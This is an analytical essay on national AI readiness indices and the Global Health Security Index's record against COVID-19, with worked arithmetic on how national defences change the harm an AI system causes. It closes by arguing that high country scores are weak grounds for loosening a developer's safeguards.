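| Assessment | What it covers | Result |
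|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, Government AI Readiness Index (2025) | How far 195 governments can use AI to benefit the public: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience | Score and rank |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), AI Preparedness Index (2023 scores) | How well 174 economies could adjust to AI: digital infrastructure, innovation, skills and labour markets, and regulation | Score |
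| UNESCO, Readiness Assessment Methodology | Inclusion, local needs and institutions in each country that takes part | Report, without a rank |

Credit Libanais counts 69 indicators in the Oxford index. Resilience, new in the 2025 edition, is only one of its six pillars. The IMF's index comes closer to measuring preparedness, though it covers economic disruption, not attacks on hospitals.

Readiness and preparedness are distinct ideas, but the Oxford readiness index and the IMF preparedness index put countries in nearly the same order. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.93 between earlier Oxford scores and the IMF's. Capable governments may be good at both, or the two indices may mostly measure how capable a government is. Other indices differ much more. For example, Estonia came 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on one from Tortoise Media that emphasises commercial AI.

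### How a composite index produces a rank

A composite index combines several indicators into one score. Its designers choose the indicators, convert them to a common scale, give each a weight and combine the results. A common conversion is:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose two countries have scores on two indicators, with equal weights.

| | First indicator | Second indicator | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
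|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 30 | 60 | √(90 × 30) ≈ 52 |
| Country B | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

Country A leads on the arithmetic mean and Country B on the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, a strength can fully offset a weakness, while the geometric mean penalises uneven scores. If the first indicator is the quality of a national cyber plan and the second is the number of people who could carry it out, the geometric mean makes more sense, because a plan is of little use without staff. As with the CoRIx scores in the ARIA pilot, choosing how to combine the scores means judging which weaknesses matter.

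The weights matter too. Even on the arithmetic mean, A leads only if the first indicator carries more than about 47% of the weight.

The order of A and B can also change when a third country drops out of the index. Suppose the second indicator is security specialists per 10,000 people, and the values run from 0 to 20. A has 6 and B has 11.6. If the country with 20 drops out and the next highest has 12, A's score on this indicator rises to 50 and B's to 97. B then leads on the arithmetic mean, 77 to 70, although neither country's number of specialists has changed.

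Real ranks can be just as sensitive to small changes in score. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the Philippines came 49th in the 2025 Oxford index with 57.76 points. Egypt came 51st with 57.5, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. If the six pillars count equally, another 1.6 points on any one of them would have brought Egypt level with the Philippines.

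Egypt had also climbed 14 places in a year. But the formula had changed since the 2024 edition, which *Data Critique* describes as averaging 40 indicators in three pillars. Egypt may have improved, or the new formula may suit it better. To find out, a minister would have to compare individual indicators that appear in both editions.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Nobody can yet test AI readiness indices against a large, well-measured AI disaster, so the best available substitute is evidence from public health. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, international commitments and "risk environment". It first appeared in October 2019, just before COVID-19. Its record matters here because Gandhi and colleagues used it to assess Australia's capacity to withstand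 biological attacks involving AI.

In the first results, countries that scored as better prepared tended to report more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their reported deaths per million. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that, in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation fell from 0.52 early in the pandemic to close to zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

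Reported deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries, because better-prepared countries also record a larger share of their deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die if infected. The researchers corrected for these differences one at a time, adjusting for national income throughout.

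| Deaths in the first 300 days | Death rate associated with a 10% higher index score |
|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 times as high |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 0.93 times as high |
| Also adjusted for age | 0.90 times as high |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure just reaches 1, which would mean no association.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11. After the researchers divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had at US death rates for each age group, the correlation was −0.39.

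The relationship is in the expected direction, but it leaves about 85% of the variation between countries unexplained. The United States had the highest index score in the world but the 41st-best result among 57 high-income countries.

The finding also depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. The association appeared with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) but disappeared with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. After adjustment for income, the p-value for the overall index was 0.0015, too high to meet the paper's own cut-off of 0.0009 for testing 57 measures. Some of the authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index. This is a reason to look for independent support, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

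Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used IHME's estimates but came to a different conclusion. They analysed infections per person and deaths per infection separately across 177 countries. After adjusting for age, income, season, altitude and other factors, they found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either outcome. Countries where people trusted one another and their government had fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have cut global infections by 40%.

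Part of the disagreement may arise because Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from the outcomes before comparing them with the index scores, but did not remove it from the scores. Richer countries tend to score higher, so this shrinks any association that exists.

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, the general condition of a society predicted outcomes better than its specific preparations for an outbreak. In the 2023 study, the risk environment category, which includes government effectiveness, inequality and public trust, had the strongest correlation with deaths (−0.59). It was also the only category whose association held when other estimates were used.

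### Islands, income and other outcomes

Geography can matter more than a readiness score. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed 142 non-island and 47 island jurisdictions separately, using pre-pandemic scores and adjusting for income and corruption. For a non-island with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, their model predicts 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 if its score were ten points higher. They found no meaningful relationship for islands, a group that includes Australia. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, probably because they could close their borders.

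Income is harder to separate from preparedness. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, so much of the overall pattern may come from the difference between the two groups. Smaller groups also make a real effect harder to detect, so this result weakens the case for the index but does not refute it.

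Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences, but the results are no clearer. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two US preparedness indices with deaths in 2020. Early on, states rated as better prepared reported more deaths. Later, a higher score on one of the indices was associated with lower excess mortality.

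*Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) used a stronger design. It followed changes over time in 191 countries, which largely cancels out fixed differences such as geography. According to Boyd and colleagues, the study found that higher scores prevented declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. Preparedness may therefore have protected ordinary health services even where its effect on COVID-19 deaths is hard to see.

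*Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* defends preparedness measures because they are meant to find gaps, and because comparing countries at one point in time is a poor way to judge the effect of filling those gaps. It also argues that the measures miss political leadership and trust, without which a country may not use the capacity it has. This is a fair defence of using the GHS Index as a checklist, but not of using its score to forecast how one country will fare.

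### What carries over to AI

Almost the same counting problem applies to AI. A country with a good cyber-response centre will detect and report more attacks than one without, so a simple comparison could again make the better-prepared country look worse. Differences in exposure would also distort the comparison, as differences in age did in the pandemic, so analysts would need failures per use, as they do for incident counts.

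Trust and effective government may matter for AI too. People won't stop using a faulty medical chatbot because of an official warning unless they believe the warning. SCAF includes state capacity among its indicators, but nobody has shown how much that capacity reduces harm from AI.

The numerical relationship between health index scores and COVID-19 deaths cannot be used to estimate how many cyberattacks a country would survive. COVID-19 was one disease that struck nearly every country within months, and researchers could compare deaths with those of earlier years. AI harms range from fraud to wrong medical advice, with no common measure or obvious baseline. Unlike a virus, attackers also look for weak targets. Closing ports to travellers has no equivalent for an open-weight model that a country's residents have already downloaded.

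### Investing for the index

An index can also change the thing it measures. Levy Yeyati, writing about Latin America, argues that governments "invest for the index" because scores affect their reputation and funding. He notes that Saudi Arabia's 2024 data and AI strategy set a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also describes anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published strategies in English to gain visibility in rankings, even when they had almost no budget to carry them out.

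Readiness indices can overlook useful work. Uruguay has strong digital public services but scores modestly on indices that emphasise patents and research papers. International assessors can also easily miss initiatives that governments document only in Spanish or Portuguese. Levy Yeyati accepts that the region lags behind but argues that the indices exaggerate the gap.

His evidence consists of examples, so it doesn't show how often governments behave this way. But Egypt's scores in the 2025 Oxford index, a perfect 100 for policy capacity and 57.5 overall, show why the worry is reasonable. Nothing suggests that Egypt wrote its policies for the index, but a government that wanted to climb the rankings quickly would find it much cheaper to write a strategy than to build a network of data centres.

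Levy Yeyati proposes an index with a common core and optional modules, such as social resilience or economic growth, that each country chooses to suit its priorities. Countries could then get credit for different kinds of progress. But a government could also choose the modules on which it already does well, so an outside body should help choose them.

### System tests and country indicators compared

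| | System test | Country indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What a system does, and sometimes what its users do next | Conditions that affect how much harm follows |
| Unit | One version of a model or application | A country, or sometimes a region |
| Data | Test questions, conversations, observed use | Public statistics, laws, surveys, expert judgement |
| Speed | Hours for a benchmark, months for a field study | Usually a year or more between editions |
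| Typical error | Assuming that a result holds in another setting | Mistaking wealth or paperwork for protection |

Readiness indices are awkward to combine with system tests because they are updated less often than AI systems. A vendor may update its model several times between two editions of an index, and the index may rely on even older statistics. Its information about society will therefore nearly always be out of date when a new system arrives. The delay matters little for the number of hospital beds, which changes slowly, but much more for the number of organisations that have installed last month's security fix.

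### Combining a failure rate with a country's defences

Suppose hospitals in two countries use the same AI application to write instructions for patients going home. A field test finds a dangerous error in 2% of the instructions. In the first country, pharmacists and follow-up calls catch 90% of these errors before they do harm, compared with 50% in the second.

harmful outcomes = failure rate × (1 − share of failures absorbed)

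| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Failures absorbed | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful outcomes | 0.2% | 1% |
| Patients harmed per 100,000 instructions | 200 | 1,000 |

The same application does five times as much harm in the second country, and a system test alone would not show the difference. The calculation also helps the second country choose a remedy. The harm there would halve if the developer cut the failure rate to 1%, or if hospitals caught 75% of errors instead of 50%, and the country can compare the costs of the two.

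The hospitals would have to measure the 90% and the 50% themselves, for example by planting errors in practice instructions and counting how many the pharmacists notice. No published index supplies these figures, and a score of 90 for a health system does not mean that its staff catch nine errors in ten. Country indicators can suggest where to look, for example by showing a shortage of pharmacists.

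The formula also assumes that failures are as likely where defences are strong as where they are weak, which is often untrue. Suppose the first country's city hospitals and rural clinics differ in ways its averages don't show.

| | Share of instructions | Failure rate | Failures absorbed | Patients harmed per 100,000 instructions nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospitals | 80% | 1% | 95% | 40 |
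| Rural clinics | 20% | 6% | 70% | 360 |
| Whole country | 100% | 2% | 90% (average over all instructions) | 400 |

The national averages are still 2% and 90%, but the true rate of harm is 0.4%, twice the estimate. Nine in ten of the injured patients went to rural clinics. Measuring both quantities in the same places and multiplying before averaging would correct the estimate.

Many failures can also happen at once. If pharmacists can correct 100 instructions a day and a faulty update produces 1,000 bad ones in a day, they will correct at most 10%, however well they did the month before. A country that buys the same model for all its hospitals should therefore test its defences under a surge of errors as well as on an ordinary day.

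### Should a resilient country get weaker safeguards?

The arithmetic seems to support Gandhi and colleagues' proposal to match safeguards to a country's resilience. If a developer relaxed its safeguards in the first country and the failure rate doubled to 4%, the rate of harm there would rise to 0.4%, still well below the second country's 1%.

That calculation fails when harm crosses borders. Suppose the system is now a general assistant that can help with fraud, and the rates are unchanged. Suppose also that 30% of the failures that begin in the first country affect people in the second, where defences stop only half of them.

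| Where the victims live | Harm at a 2% failure rate | Harm at a 4% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First country | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| Second country | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| Total | 0.44% | 0.88% |

The total is more than twice the 0.4% the developer expected, and about two-thirds of the harm falls on people in the second country, who gain nothing from the looser rules.

Even for harms that stay within one country, a readiness index is weak evidence for removing a safeguard. A developer that had relied on the GHS Index in 2019 would have relaxed its precautions most in the United States. Trusting the score too much could also harm the public, whereas being too strict would deprive some users of a useful answer.

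Adjusting safeguards to local conditions can still be justified. Unnecessary refusals have downsides, and a hospital whose pharmacists caught 90% of planted errors has good evidence that it can manage a tool that another hospital should not use unsupervised. But that evidence comes from the hospital, not from a country score, and it covers only one kind of error. A low country score is a good reason to test more carefully or release a system more slowly there, but a high score should not be used to lower the minimum level of protection.
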